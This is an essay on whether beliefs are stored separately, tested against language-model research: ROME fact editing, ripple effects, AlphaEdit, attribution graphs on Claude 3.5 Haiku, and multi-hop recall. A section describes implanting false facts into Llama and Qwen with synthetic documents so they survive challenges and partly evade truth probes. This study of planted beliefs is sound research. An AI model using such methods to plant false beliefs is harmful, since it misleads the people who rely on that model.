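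This theory requires a network to meet the three conditions and also to be able to copy a belief into a second fragment, change one copy without changing the other, and move a belief out of a fragment while the rest stay where they are. The network for Lewis cannot change one copy separately, because its two fragments share one state instead of having a copy each. If we make its output weights unequal, the street and the railway stop being parallel under both cues.

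This is why the data-structure theory comes closest to propositional modularity. Its fragments contain beliefs that are stored representations, each with its own causes and effects. It is also the most vulnerable of the three theories to the 1990 argument. If no state or aspect of a network corresponds to the belief that the street and the railway are parallel, the mind has nothing to copy or move. Such a network could still have fragments as Lewis and Stalnaker describe them, and Elga and Rayo could still write down its access table.

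Bendaña and Mandelbaum see no important difference between two databases that the mind can access one at a time and a single database of which it can access only half. So two fragments could share all their weights, provided that cues selected between them. That would keep the fragments separate, but the processes that copy and move beliefs would still require beliefs that can change one at a time.

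Some of the evidence for the theory does not require this. After experimenters teach a dog that a bell means food, they can take it to another room and ring the bell without food until it stops salivating. When they return the dog to the first room, it salivates at the bell again. Bendaña and Mandelbaum infer that the original association survived in a fragment that was inactive during the second round of training. But they also describe the result as a relation between the bell, the food and the context. A superposed memory could store that relation by making the room part of the key, as in the linear memory for Clouseau, without keeping a separate data structure for each room.

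They also discuss a 1994 experiment by Johnson and Seifert. Participants read thirteen messages about a warehouse fire. The fifth said there were cans of oil paint and gas cylinders in the room where the fire started, and the next message retracted this. Ten minutes later, 90% of those who had seen the correction still mentioned these materials when they answered questions about the fire. Over 90% could also recall the correction. Bendaña and Mandelbaum conclude that the participants believed both messages and that the type of question determined which belief they used.

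This is good evidence for selection by a cue but weaker evidence for fragments, since each message could be a separate item that certain questions bring to mind. To show that the retracted message belonged to a larger body of information, we would want to find other beliefs that came and went with it.

A 2008 study by Hupbach and colleagues is more helpful, because it concerns whole lists. Participants memorized twenty objects and later learned a second list. Before the second list, the experimenters reminded one group of the first learning session. When this group later tried to recall the first list, they included many objects from the second, but they did not mix objects from the first list into the second. Bendaña and Mandelbaum propose that the reminder reopened the first fragment, which then took in the new objects. The reminded group also learned the second list in the original room,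 while the other group learned it in a new room with a different experimenter, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reminder. Still, if memory were a single undivided store, we would not expect errors in only one direction.

### Whether fragments are causes

In *Seeing and believing* (2008), Andy Egan wrote that people have several systems of belief that drive different parts of their behaviour in different contexts. If this is literally true, these systems, or fragments, cause behaviour. In *Against fragmentation*, the philosopher Aaron Norby argues that talk of fragments only redescribes the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

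Norby considers a law that a fragmentationist might propose: if you believe something, then whenever the fragment containing it is active, you are disposed to act as if it is true. He says that we have no idea what it is for a fragment to be active, except that its beliefs guide behaviour. The law then means only that when you are disposed to act as if something is true, you are disposed to act as if it is true, so it doesn't explain behaviour. If psychologists discover which circumstances bring out which beliefs, we can predict behaviour from those findings without mentioning fragments.

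This objection succeeds if we consider beliefs one at a time. But a claim about fragments also concerns which beliefs work together, and that is not trivial. Norby's own example shows that dividing the same kinds of belief differently leads to different predictions. He adapts Lewis's case to a man called Magellan, who has three similar beliefs about Apple Street and Banana Street. Magellan sometimes acts on his two beliefs about which way the streets run, and at other times on his belief that they are parallel. So his beliefs about direction are in one fragment, whereas Lewis's were in different ones. Magellan can conclude that his streets meet at a right angle, which Lewis could not conclude about the street and the railway. Lewis could infer the direction of one from the direction of the other, which Magellan never does.

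We can also avoid the circularity by identifying the active fragment without looking at the behaviour we want to explain. In the network for Lewis, the hidden unit takes the value 1 or 2 before anyone asks about the street or the railway. If we hold it at 2 while he is on foot, both answers change to north–south, which is good reason to call its state a cause of the answers. In people, we would need some comparable measure of memory. Norby points out that psychologists do use "activation" for processes they can study independently of behaviour, but that activated knowledge sometimes goes unused. If we used "activation" in that sense, the law would no longer be trivial, but it might be false.

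Norby has a further reason to doubt that fragments are psychologically real. Memories in the same memory system often have different cues. A picture of an octopus can activate what someone knows about octopuses but not her beliefs about spiders, although both probably belong to a system for animals. So that system would have to be divided into different fragments. This is a reason not to identify fragments with the large memory systems that psychologists already recognize, but Bendaña and Mandelbaum's fragments are much smaller. Their view has a more serious problem if every memory has its own set of cues, which only partly overlaps with any other memory's, because there might then be no stable bodies of information that come into use together.

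Even if there are such bodies, they may not be bodies of *belief*. Norby borrows an example from Stalnaker in which you say that a man with a gold tooth stole your hat. I know that the tooth isn't gold, but I accept the description to keep the conversation moving. What I accept for the conversation could meet all three conditions. I may draw conclusions from it while we talk and keep it apart from what I believe. A network that meets the conditions has fragments of information, but we need further argument to show that they are fragments of belief.

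Not every failure to combine information comes from fragmentation, either. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* treats the two notions in its title as distinct explanations of limited access. For example, most people know how to spell "dreamt" but are slow to answer when asked for an English word ending in "mt". Elga and Rayo describe this as a difference in access, but it might just take time to search a single store of words by their last letters. To tell these explanations apart, we would have to see whether a change of cue makes a whole body of related information available or only this one answer.

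### Fragments without separate beliefs, and the reverse

The 1990 paper is about whether single beliefs are separate from each other, while theories of fragmentation are about whether whole bodies of belief are. A mind could have either kind of separateness without the other.

Suppose a network can draw conclusions from what it has learned without containing separable beliefs. Then we could join two such networks with a switch that sends each question to one or the other depending on the cue. We could train the first on what Lewis relies on when he is on foot and the second on what he relies on when he is on the train. The pair would combine information within each network but not across the two, and we could retrain one without affecting the other. The pair would therefore have fragments, but by hypothesis the individual beliefs within each fragment would still not be separable. So anyone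 who accepts the 1990 description of distributed networks should also accept that such networks could make up a fragmented mind.

Ramsey, Stich and Garon would presumably say that this mind has no beliefs. But in *Reduction of Mind*, Lewis says that if nothing perfectly fits the role folk psychology gives to a mental state, we should apply the name to something that fits well enough. A fragment that contains the information that Nassau Street runs east–west, and guides Lewis's walks accordingly, does much of what we expect of a belief, although it does not do this one proposition at a time.

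The linear memory for Clouseau shows the reverse, separate beliefs without fragments. With orthogonal keys, it passes both the single-change test and the selective-activity test. But Clouseau has no fragments, or at most fragments with one member each, because nothing groups some of his facts together or keeps them apart from the rest. If a question puts both keys on the inputs, he recalls both facts. The rival picture of a single web of belief also has separate beliefs without fragments, since it makes all of a person's beliefs available at once. If Norby is right that each memory has its own cues, human memory would be a third example, though with much more limited access.

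Clouseau could also have fragments. His beliefs about the hotel and the train might both belong to a fragment containing what he knows about the village, and the butler's story might activate the whole fragment. A theory of fragments would then explain why he thought of the village rather than Paris. It would not explain which of the two beliefs he used to work out that the butler was lying, because that would require his memory to select between beliefs within the fragment too.

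## Changing one fact in a language model

Network A learned sixteen sentences, and a simple rule could cover them all. A language model has learned many facts that no rule connects, such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in, so it provides a fairer test of whether a network can gain or lose one belief without changing others. If researchers can change a model's weights so that it gives Rome as the tower's location, without altering anything else it has learned, the model passes the single-change test for that fact.

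Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced an influential method for making such changes, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They used it on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, which have 1.5 billion and 6 billion weights and are small and old by today's standards. They tre
 a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "the Eiffel Tower", "is in" and "Paris".

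### Tracing a fact through the model

Before editing a model, Meng and colleagues looked for the activations it depends on to recall a fact. They used a technique called causal tracing, which runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of".

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers save its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that encode "The Eiffel Tower", and the model usually loses the answer.
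3. In the restored run, they add the noise again but put back one saved activation, such as the residual stream at "Tower" after a certain layer. If "Paris" becomes likely again, that activation carries much of what the model needs.

Across 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL predicted correctly, the noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the stream at the end of the prompt helped, as expected, because the model's prediction is computed from the stream there. But restoring it at the last token of the subject also raised the probability, by 8.7 percentage points at layer 15. Most of this effect seemed to come from the MLP blocks. Restoring their outputs at that token, ten layers at a time, raised the probability by up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

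Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers retrieve properties of the subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name, and that attention later copies those properties to the end of the prompt. This pattern holds on average, but some facts don't fit it. For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, for example, the token that mattered was "Mitsubishi".

Tracing shows where a fact comes into use, because it works on activations. A standing belief would have to be in the weights.

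### Writing a fact into the weights

Meng and colleagues treat the table of weights that follows the hidden units in an MLP block as a linear memory like Clouseau's. The key is the pattern of activation across the hidden units when the model reads "Tower", and the value is what the block then adds to the residual stream. The hidden units are not linear, but the key is their output, so Clouseau's arithmetic applies to this table.

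Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome takes three steps. The editor first runs the model on fifty short random texts that each end with "The Eiffel Tower", and averages the hidden activations at "Tower" to get the key, k\*. The editor then searches for a value, v\*, that makes "Rome" likely when the block outputs it at that token. The search also penalizes changes to how the model continues "The Eiffel Tower is a", so that the tower remains a tower. Finally, the editor changes the table of weights from W to

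W_new = W + (v\* − W k\*) (C⁻¹ k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀ C⁻¹ k\*).

The difference v\* − W k\* is the same kind of correction that revised Clouseau's belief about the train. The new part is C, the sum of k kᵀ over the keys already in use. It measures how often those keys point in each direction. Meng and colleagues estimate C from a sample of Wikipedia text.

The formula gives exactly v\* for the key k\*. For any other key k, it changes the output by the correction multiplied by

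(k\*ᵀ C⁻¹ k) / (k\*ᵀ C⁻¹ k\*),

which is the crosstalk from the edit. If the old weights were already the best fit to the old facts, then of all the changes that give v\* for k\*, this one adds the least squared error across the old keys.

A memory with two inputs shows what the inverse of C does. Suppose the key (1, 0) has come up 100 times in ordinary text and the key (0, 1) only once, and we want to change the answer for k\* = (1, 1). If we wrote the correction along k\*, the answers for both old keys would change by half the correction. C has 100 and 1 on its diagonal, so C⁻¹k\* is (0.01, 1). Writing the correction along C⁻¹k\* instead changes the answer for the common key by only about 1% of the correction and the answer for the rare key by about 99%. If the correction has length 1, the total squared change over every use of the old keys falls from about 25 to about 1.

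So the inverse protects common keys at the expense of rare ones that resemble the edited one. When only a few keys overlap, it can protect them all. For Clouseau's three overlapping keys, the formula gives the pattern (0.5, 0, 0.5, 1), which is the one that repaired his belief about the train without changing what he recalled about the hotels. (His three keys leave one direction unused, so C has no ordinary inverse there, and we need the standard substitute, the pseudoinverse.)

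### Reliability, generalization and specificity

To test edits, Meng and colleagues wrote CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements. An edit is reliable if the model prefers the new answer to the old one, and it generalizes if the model still does so when the wording changes. To measure specificity, they asked about similar subjects for which the old answer is still right, such as the Louvre after an edit about the Eiffel Tower. They chose similar subjects because an edit is most likely to affect those by mistake. The table shows the percentage of cases in which GPT-2 XL preferred the appropriate answer, over 7,500 edits.

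| Method | Edited statement | Reworded statement | Neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Ordinary training on the new statement, one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| The same, with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| MEND, a network trained to make edits | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

The unedited model was right about only 78.1% of the neighbours, so ROME lowered its score by less than three points. On GPT-J, ROME scored 99.9%, 99.1% and 78.9%, and the unedited model scored 83.0% on neighbours. These scores are lenient because they measure only which of two answers is more probable. But the edited models also wrote new text that fitted the edit. On their project page, Meng and colleagues report that the edited GPT-J placed the tower in Rome when the prompt was about travelling to it from Berlin, and named sights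 in Rome when asked what was nearby.

Ordinary training on a single statement did much worse with neighbours, leaving GPT-J right about only 10.3% of them. ROME shows that a much more selective change to the same weights was possible, though someone who had tried only ordinary training could reasonably have concluded that the facts were inseparable. Critics of the 1990 argument had suggested that someone who understood a network well enough could change one proposition and leave the others alone. ROME's result is the best evidence so far that they were right about at least some networks.

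### Whether an edit replaces a stored item

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that tracing a fact to a layer of GPT-J did not predict better edits at that layer. This counts against the idea that ROME takes out a belief about Paris and puts in one about Rome, because edits should then work best where tracing locates the old fact. The paper tested 652 facts that GPT-J could state correctly. At layer 6, where this model is usually edited, edits did slightly worse on facts with stronger tracing effects, with a correlation of −0.13. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. Tracing also placed many facts outside layers 4 to 9, the range normally used for editing, even though edits within that range could change them.

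Hase and colleagues then measured how much of the variation in editing success each factor explained. The choice of layer explained 94.7%, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%. The gain was small partly because edits achieved, on average, over 96% of the possible improvement at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But tracing also added little when they measured success by rewordings or neighbours instead. The same was true for other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact, which is closer to what happened to Henry. Tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation.

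They suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute, because all the layers add their outputs to the same stream. We can correct an encyclopedia by pasting a slip of paper over a sentence, whether or not the sentence underneath could have been cut out cleanly. Similarly, a successful edit shows that we can add one new association, but not that the old one was a separate item in the weights.

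This doesn't make the model fail the single-change test, which doesn't require a belief to have its own location. Animals may also learn by overriding, as the dog that salivated at the bell again in the first room seems to have done. But an implanted fact might be more separate than the facts around it. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes how the regular form of a rank-one change can help identify the edited layer. Nobody has shown that facts learned in ordinary training are stored this separately.

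### Ripple effects

If a language model is edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, its other answers should change to match: the tower is now in Italy, and Rome has a famous iron tower. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call these further changes ripple effects, and built a benchmark to test whether they occur. The benchmark uses 2,000 recent facts, 1,000 random ones and 1,000 about popular subjects. They counted only successful edits, and only test questions for which the model had the relevant knowledge before the edit.

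One of the edits gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The table shows GPT-2 XL's accuracy on each kind of question after ROME edits, averaged over the three sets of facts.

| Kind of question | Example | Correct after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Logical consequence of the new fact | Who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling? | 26.5% |
| Step from the new fact to a fact about its object | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | 37.9% |
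| Indirect description of the subject | Who is the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | 37.7% |
| Another fact about the subject, which should stay the same | Who is Prince's mother? | 37.6% |

Average accuracy ranged from 38% to 66% across the models and editing methods tested. The models did much better when a question used another name for the subject, such as "Prince Roger Nelson", answering at least 87% of these questions correctly in every setting.

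*But is it really in Rome?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives informal examples of the same problem. After the edit, GPT-2 placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome if the prompt contained the words "Eiffel Tower". But when the prompt started from Rome, the model wrote about the Colosseum, and when it started from Paris, the model still placed the tower in Paris. Another edit changed the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The model gave English when the prompt used her name, but French when the prompt described her by a film she had been in. Meng and colleagues also say that their edits work in one direction, so changing both "The Space Needle is in Seattle" and its reverse takes two edits.

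The last row of the table shows a different kind of failure, which is more serious for the single-change test because a new sibling is no reason to change the answer about Prince's mother. ROME's choice of key may explain this failure. The key represents the subject, and the model computes it before it processes the words that specify the relation. The value therefore has to carry everything that this block contributes about Prince, including his mother, his profession and his birthplace. ROME replaces the whole value, and only the penalty on "Prince is a" discourages changes to the other properties. A better search might find a value that changes one property and keeps the rest, but this method changes something closer to a file on Prince than to a single proposition.

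The model may still store some of the facts it got wrong after an edit. Cohen and colleagues also tried leaving the weights unchanged and starting the prompt with "Imagine that", followed by the new fact. On the random facts, LLaMA then correctly answered 69.6% of the questions about things that should have stayed the same, compared with 38.9% after ROME. About 30% of the answers were still wrong, even though the model had lost no stored facts. So something can interfere with the recall of a fact that is still stored, and this may explain some of ROME's failures.

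The changes that do spread often seem to follow similarity instead of logic. The LessWrong post describes an edit to GPT-2 that replaced milk as the source of cheese. The model's answer also changed for some particular cheeses, but not for "fromage", the French word for cheese. Editing "cheddar" seemed to affect the other words more than editing "cheese" did, although a general fact about cheese should carry over to cheddar but not the reverse. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) proposes that ripple effects come mainly from correlation in the model's internal space. If that is right, much of the spread is crosstalk, even when it happens to produce a correct consequence.

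Researchers were still working on ripple effects in 2026. Baser and colleagues tried to predict them from how entangled a model's representations are, and *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) treats an edit and its neighbourhood together.

### Many edits in sequence

Henry learns new facts every day, and each one leaves nearly all his older beliefs unchanged. In a model, the side effects of edits add up. Suppose each edit shifts an unrelated answer by 1% of a typical correction. If the shifts point in random directions, their total grows with the square root of the number of edits, so 100 edits shift the answer by about 10% of a typical correction. If they all point the same way, 100 edits shift it by a full typical correction. ROME also computes C once, in advance, so it gives no extra protection to facts added by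 earlier edits.

According to the LessWrong post, ROME could make only about ten edits before the model's performance suffered. Its successor, MEMIT, spreads each edit over five or six layers and can make thousands. In a 2024 paper on editing at scale, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli describe the damage from continued editing as "gradual and catastrophic forgetting".

*AlphaEdit* (2024) tries to prevent this by confining edits to a null space. The null space of a set of keys is the set of directions that have no overlap with any of them. For Clouseau's three keys, it contains the pattern (1, 0, −1, 0) and its multiples. Anything we write into his memory along that pattern leaves all three answers exactly as they were. In general, if P is the operation that keeps only the part of a change that lies in the null space, then P k = 0 for every protected key k, and

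(W + ΔP) k = W k

for any change Δ. ROME allows some disturbance and keeps it small, while this method aims for none. But Clouseau can use his spare direction only for a fact whose key overlaps with it, and after one such fact it is no longer spare. In a large model, the keys probably use every direction at least a little, so an editor has to treat some rarely used directions as empty.

Damage from repeated editing is weak evidence against separate beliefs. The unedited model learned thousands of facts through training, so a single set of weights can clearly hold them all. The editing procedure fails to reach such weights one fact at a time. That failure does count against the model as an account of Henry, who can take on facts one at a time without an outside editor.

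### Training on synthetic documents

Another way to implant a fact is to train the model on many documents written as if it were true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared this method with AlphaEdit and with stating the fact in the prompt. They compared the methods on belief depth, which they define by three properties: whether the model uses the fact in related contexts, whether it keeps to the fact when challenged, and whether its internal representation of the fact resembles those of facts it had already learned.

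They implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. The facts ranged from plausible news, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries, to the obviously false claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. For each fact, they wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true. A language model turned these into 40,000 documents, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers. They then trained Llama on these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The web pages, together with a tag at the start of each synthetic document, kept the model from bringing up the new fact in unrelated conversations.

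The researchers tested generality without stating the fact in their prompts. For the false claim that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, they asked the model for smart oven code, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last. To test robustness, they told the model that its training had included something false and that it should reason from first principles. They also had a second model argue against the claim over four turns.

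Models trained on the documents usually passed both kinds of test, except on the most obvious falsehoods. Models that had the fact only in their prompt used it in related tasks but often abandoned it when challenged. AlphaEdit did poorly throughout, often implanting one aspect of a fact but not a coherent belief. The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit, since Slocum and colleagues had to break each detailed story into one-sentence edits, but its failures resemble those Cohen and colleagues found.

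More reasoning also made little difference. Slocum and colleagues implanted six facts in Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons before it answers, and let it use up to 1,200 tokens to examine its beliefs critically. It seldom rejected the implanted facts.

They trained a simple classifier to tell true statements from false ones by the model's activations. After document training, it mostly labelled the implanted claims true and the original facts false, so by this measure the new claims had displaced the old ones. In a stricter test on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, they implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones together, then looked for any linear difference in activations between the false implants and true statements in general. They found one for most of the false facts, but not for those about events after the model's original training data, nor for three of the five about earlier events. A detectable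 difference does not necessarily mean disbelief, because the unusual style of the synthetic documents could also have produced it.

The results show that ordinary changes to shared weights can give a model one new belief that it uses widely. But this is a less pure case of a single change than ROME's, because the documents describe a whole world that fits the new fact, including its reasons and consequences, so the model may also gain dozens of supporting beliefs. The tests also measure how widely the model uses the new fact, not whether everything unrelated stayed the same. That use has limits. A model given the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

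### Missed implications and separate beliefs

A missed consequence doesn't obviously count against separate beliefs. A list of sentences would also miss consequences if someone changed one line and left the others alone. In the ordinary sense of knowing, Henry can know that his keys are in the refrigerator without having concluded that they will be cold. If every edit automatically updated everything it implied, we might suspect that the model stored something more like a map, where one fact can't change without changing others.

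Frances Egan notes that no belief is ever lost entirely on its own. When Henry forgets that his keys are in the refrigerator, he also stops believing that there is something metal in it, unless he has another reason to think so. As with the tacit beliefs about the number of planets, losing this belief is not evidence against separate storage. If the model inferred that the Eiffel Tower is in France from its being in Paris, an edit that removes the belief about Paris should also remove the one about France. But the model's training text probably said many times that the tower is in France, and the model may have stored this separately. In that case, the edit leaves it with two inconsistent beliefs.

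If this defence is right and the consequences are separate beliefs that the edit didn't touch, the model should keep giving its old answers to questions about them. Cohen and colleagues sorted 200 failures for each combination of model and method, covering all their kinds of question. After ROME edits, the models gave the old answer in only 20% to 27% of these failures. In 31% to 45%, they avoided answering, with phrases like "unknown", and in the rest they named something wrong or wrote unrelated text. So untouched beliefs explain only a minority of the failures. When LLaMA had the new fact in its prompt instead of its weights, 18% of its failures were wrong or unrelated answers, compared with 34.5% after ROME, which suggests that the edit itself did some damage. GPT-2 showed no such difference.

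Another objection is that an association with so few consequences is not a belief, since beliefs are supposed to cause other beliefs and behaviour through their content. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) distinguishes a model that only produces a likely string from one whose answer reflects an internal link between two concepts. An edit that works when the prompt says "Eiffel Tower", but not when it says "Rome" or describes the tower, looks closer to the first. But one-way access doesn't rule out belief. Jack couldn't name the person in apartment 23-H, but nobody would deny that he had a belief about Beatrice Ogden's address. The trained models of Slocum and colleagues are less open to the objection, because they apply a new fact to tasks that never mention it.

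It is also unclear which consequences *should* follow from some edits. If the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, "the famous tower in Paris" might now refer to another tower or to nothing, and someone who learned of the change could reasonably wonder whether the tower had moved or had always been in Rome. Slocum and colleagues face a similar question about whether an inverse cube law of gravity would change the length of the year or something else would keep it the same. They wrote their long descriptions partly to settle such questions.

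Henry's keys raise no such difficulties, because so little depends on where they are. Less connected facts also seem easier to edit. When Cohen and colleagues used ROME on GPT-J, the edited model got the logical consequences right 53.8% of the time for random subjects, but only 5.5% for popular ones. The Eiffel Tower is therefore a harder test than the common-sense example of Henry's keys. But this doesn't excuse a changed answer about Prince's mother, because even a well-connected belief about his siblings should be able to change without affecting the model's answers about her.

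## Two-step questions: which stored fact did the work?

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this by combining two stored facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas. But Dallas and Austin probably appear together in many texts, so the model might also have learned a direct association between them. Either route would be enough to produce the answer, just as either of Clouseau's beliefs was enough for his conclusion.

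Editing experiments test whether one fact can change alone. The selective-activity test requires finding out which stored items produced a particular answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tried to do this for the Dallas question in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, using attribution graphs, which are diagrams that show how much each part of a model's computation contributed to an output.

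### Building an attribution graph

Hidden units are poor parts for such a diagram because superposition often gives one unit several unrelated roles. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore train a cross-layer transcoder to stand in for the model's MLP blocks. Its units are called features, and training penalizes it for having many active at once. The largest one for Haiku has 30 million features, with about 235 active at an average token. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it and the words it promotes.

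They then build a graph for one prompt:

1. They run the model and record which features are active. Where the stand-in's output differs from that of the real MLP blocks, they add an "error node" that makes up the difference.
2. They hold the attention patterns fixed, so that each head draws on the same earlier tokens as it did in the original run.
3. They calculate how much each active feature adds to the total input of each later one.
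4. They remove the parts with little influence on the answer, and group features with related meanings by hand.

The third step is simple because the first two make the direct effects linear. If feature *s* has activation a_s, its contribution to a later feature *t* is

A_s→t = a_s · w_s→t,

where w_s→t is the strength of the connection between them on that prompt. The total input to *t* is the sum of these contributions. Suppose a Texas feature with an activation of 2 has a connection of strength 1.5 to a feature that promotes "Austin", and a feature for capitals adds 1. The total is 4, and the Texas feature supplies 75% of it. This is the same arithmetic that gave each fact's share in Clouseau's linear memory, except that it has to be redone for every prompt.

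### Texas, California and the direct route

In the graph for the Dallas prompt, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for "capital" activate features that promote the names of capitals. The Texas features and the capital-name features then both contribute to features that promote "Austin". The graph also contains direct connections from Dallas features to Austin features, so the two-step route and the shortcut are active together.

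The graph describes the stand-in, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing activations in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became less active, but the features that promote capitals hardly changed. Haiku then named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that promote capitals, Haiku completed the sentence with something that was not a capital.

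They also replaced the intermediate step. They identified a group of features for California using a similar prompt about Oakland. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned Dallas. Other substitutions also worked, but some required stronger activations, notably when the substitute was not a US state.

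Ramsey and colleagues thought it made no sense to ask whether a particular proposition had contributed to one of Network A's answers. For Haiku, we can at least ask whether the answer depended on an intermediate representation of Texas, and the substitution is good evidence that it could depend on one.

### What the substitution shows about the route

We can't tell which route Haiku used by suppressing the Dallas features, because both routes start from them. Replacing the Texas features with California features is more informative, since it changes the two-step route and leaves the Dallas features alone. But the result depends on how strongly the researchers activate the California features.

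Suppose two models each give "Austin" a score of 4. The two-step route contributes 3 of those points in the first model and 1 in the second, and the direct route contributes the rest. The table shows what happens if we redirect the two-step contribution from "Austin" to "Sacramento", first at its original strength and then at four times that strength.

| Model | Original strength | Four times the strength |
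|---|---|---|
| Mostly two-step | Sacramento 3, Austin 1 | Sacramento 12, Austin 1 |
| Mostly direct | Sacramento 1, Austin 3 | Sacramento 4, Austin 3 |

At four times the strength, both models answer "Sacramento", even though the second originally relied mostly on the direct route. So a strong substitution can show that the two-step route exists and can determine the answer, but not that the original answer depended mainly on it. Suppression raises a similar problem because Lindsey and colleagues set features to a negative multiple of their original activation rather than to zero, which can make features that had made "Austin" more likely make it less likely.

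The opposite mistake is also possible. If someone removed the Texas features and Haiku still answered "Austin", the direct route might have been enough by itself. Stich raised this problem of the fallback belief against Clark.

If an attribution graph is accurate, its contributions avoid both mistakes because they measure what each route added in the actual run. For Dallas, both routes seem to have contributed. Haiku is therefore more like Alice on a day when she went to the office for both of her reasons than like a Clouseau who reasoned only from the train. But the selective-activity test also requires that a relevant belief can sometimes stay inert, and the Dallas experiment doesn't provide a case of this.

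We would need some prompts on which a model reaches an answer mainly by one route, and others on which the same model reaches the same answer mainly by the second route, with both routes available in every case. Such prompts may be hard to find. Lindsey and colleagues report that almost every prompt they investigated had several pathways running in parallel.

### Limits of attribution graphs

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, and even these capture only a small part of what the model does. Neuronpedia, a website with tools for studying models, describes replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and other groups, so the method no longer depends on one team's work. But the main difficulties come from the method itself.

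The stand-in for Haiku is imperfect, with a normalized reconstruction error of about 22%. Ameisen and colleagues also trained a stand-in for a smaller, 18-layer model. When they ran it without error nodes, its most likely next token matched the original model's on only half of the test prompts, which excluded very easy predictions. Error nodes restore the match on a given prompt, but they have no inputs in the graph, so nobody can trace where their contributions came from.

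A stand-in could produce the right outputs but compute them differently from the original model. To check, Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to both. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine of about 0.8, but the differences grew over further layers. In another test, one feature's influence on another in the graph correlated at 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. The graphs are accurate enough to suggest which routes are worth testing, but I would not trust them to distinguish a 55% share from a 45% share.

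The stand-in can also make routes look shorter than they are, because each of its features can contribute to many later layers at once. In one example, a version with a separate transcoder for each layer had a seven-step chain through Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version reduced to features in the first layer. The cross-layer version also hid how Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other. The direct connection from Dallas to Austin might therefore correspond to several steps in Haiku.

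Graphs that treat attention patterns as fixed also leave out why the attention heads attended where they did. When Haiku had to choose the year the Second World War ended, its graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that was active after option B. The graph didn't show how the model had picked out 1945, because that depended on where its attention heads attended. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method for explaining attention patterns and adding those explanations to the graphs.

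The graphs' most important limitation for the selective-activity test is that they normally show only active features. Sometimes a model's answer depends on a feature being suppressed. For instance, Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, which are active by default but are suppressed by a familiar name. If a model reasoned from its information about the train because something had suppressed its information about the hotel, a standard graph would show the train information but not the suppression. Researchers can add an inactive feature to the graph, but they first have to guess which of the millions of features matters.

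### How often models take both steps

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, looked for two-step recall in LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights, without letting them write out any reasoning. They used 45,595 prompts of 52 types. One prompt is "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the intermediate step is Stevie Wonder.

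To test the first step, they compared this prompt with one about the singer of "Thriller". They converted the activations at the end of each song's title into word probabilities, and checked whether Stevie Wonder's name was more probable after "Superstition" than after "Thriller". To test the second step, they changed the activations for "Superstition" slightly to make his name more probable, and checked whether the model's predictions moved closer to its predictions for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". Chance performance on each test is 50%.

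In the smallest model, the first step succeeded for 71% of prompts at the best layer, and the second for 64%. Both succeeded for 46%, compared with a chance level of 25%. But if the two successes were unrelated, we would expect both for about 0.71 × 0.64, or 45%, of prompts. So although each step did better than chance, the combined figure adds little evidence that the first step led to the second. (The comparison is rough, since the best layer need not be the same for both steps.)

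The averages combine very different results for different types of question. In the largest model, both steps succeeded for more than 64% of prompts in 12 of the 52 types. Two unrelated steps that each succeed 80% of the time would both succeed 64% of the time. Questions about a country's national anthem, with the country identified by its president, exceeded 64% in all three models. The first step succeeded more often in larger models, reaching 78% in the largest, but the second step did not improve with size and succeeded 61% of the time in that model. Yang and colleagues think their results may underestimate two-step recall, since they looked for only one form of it and at one layer at a time.

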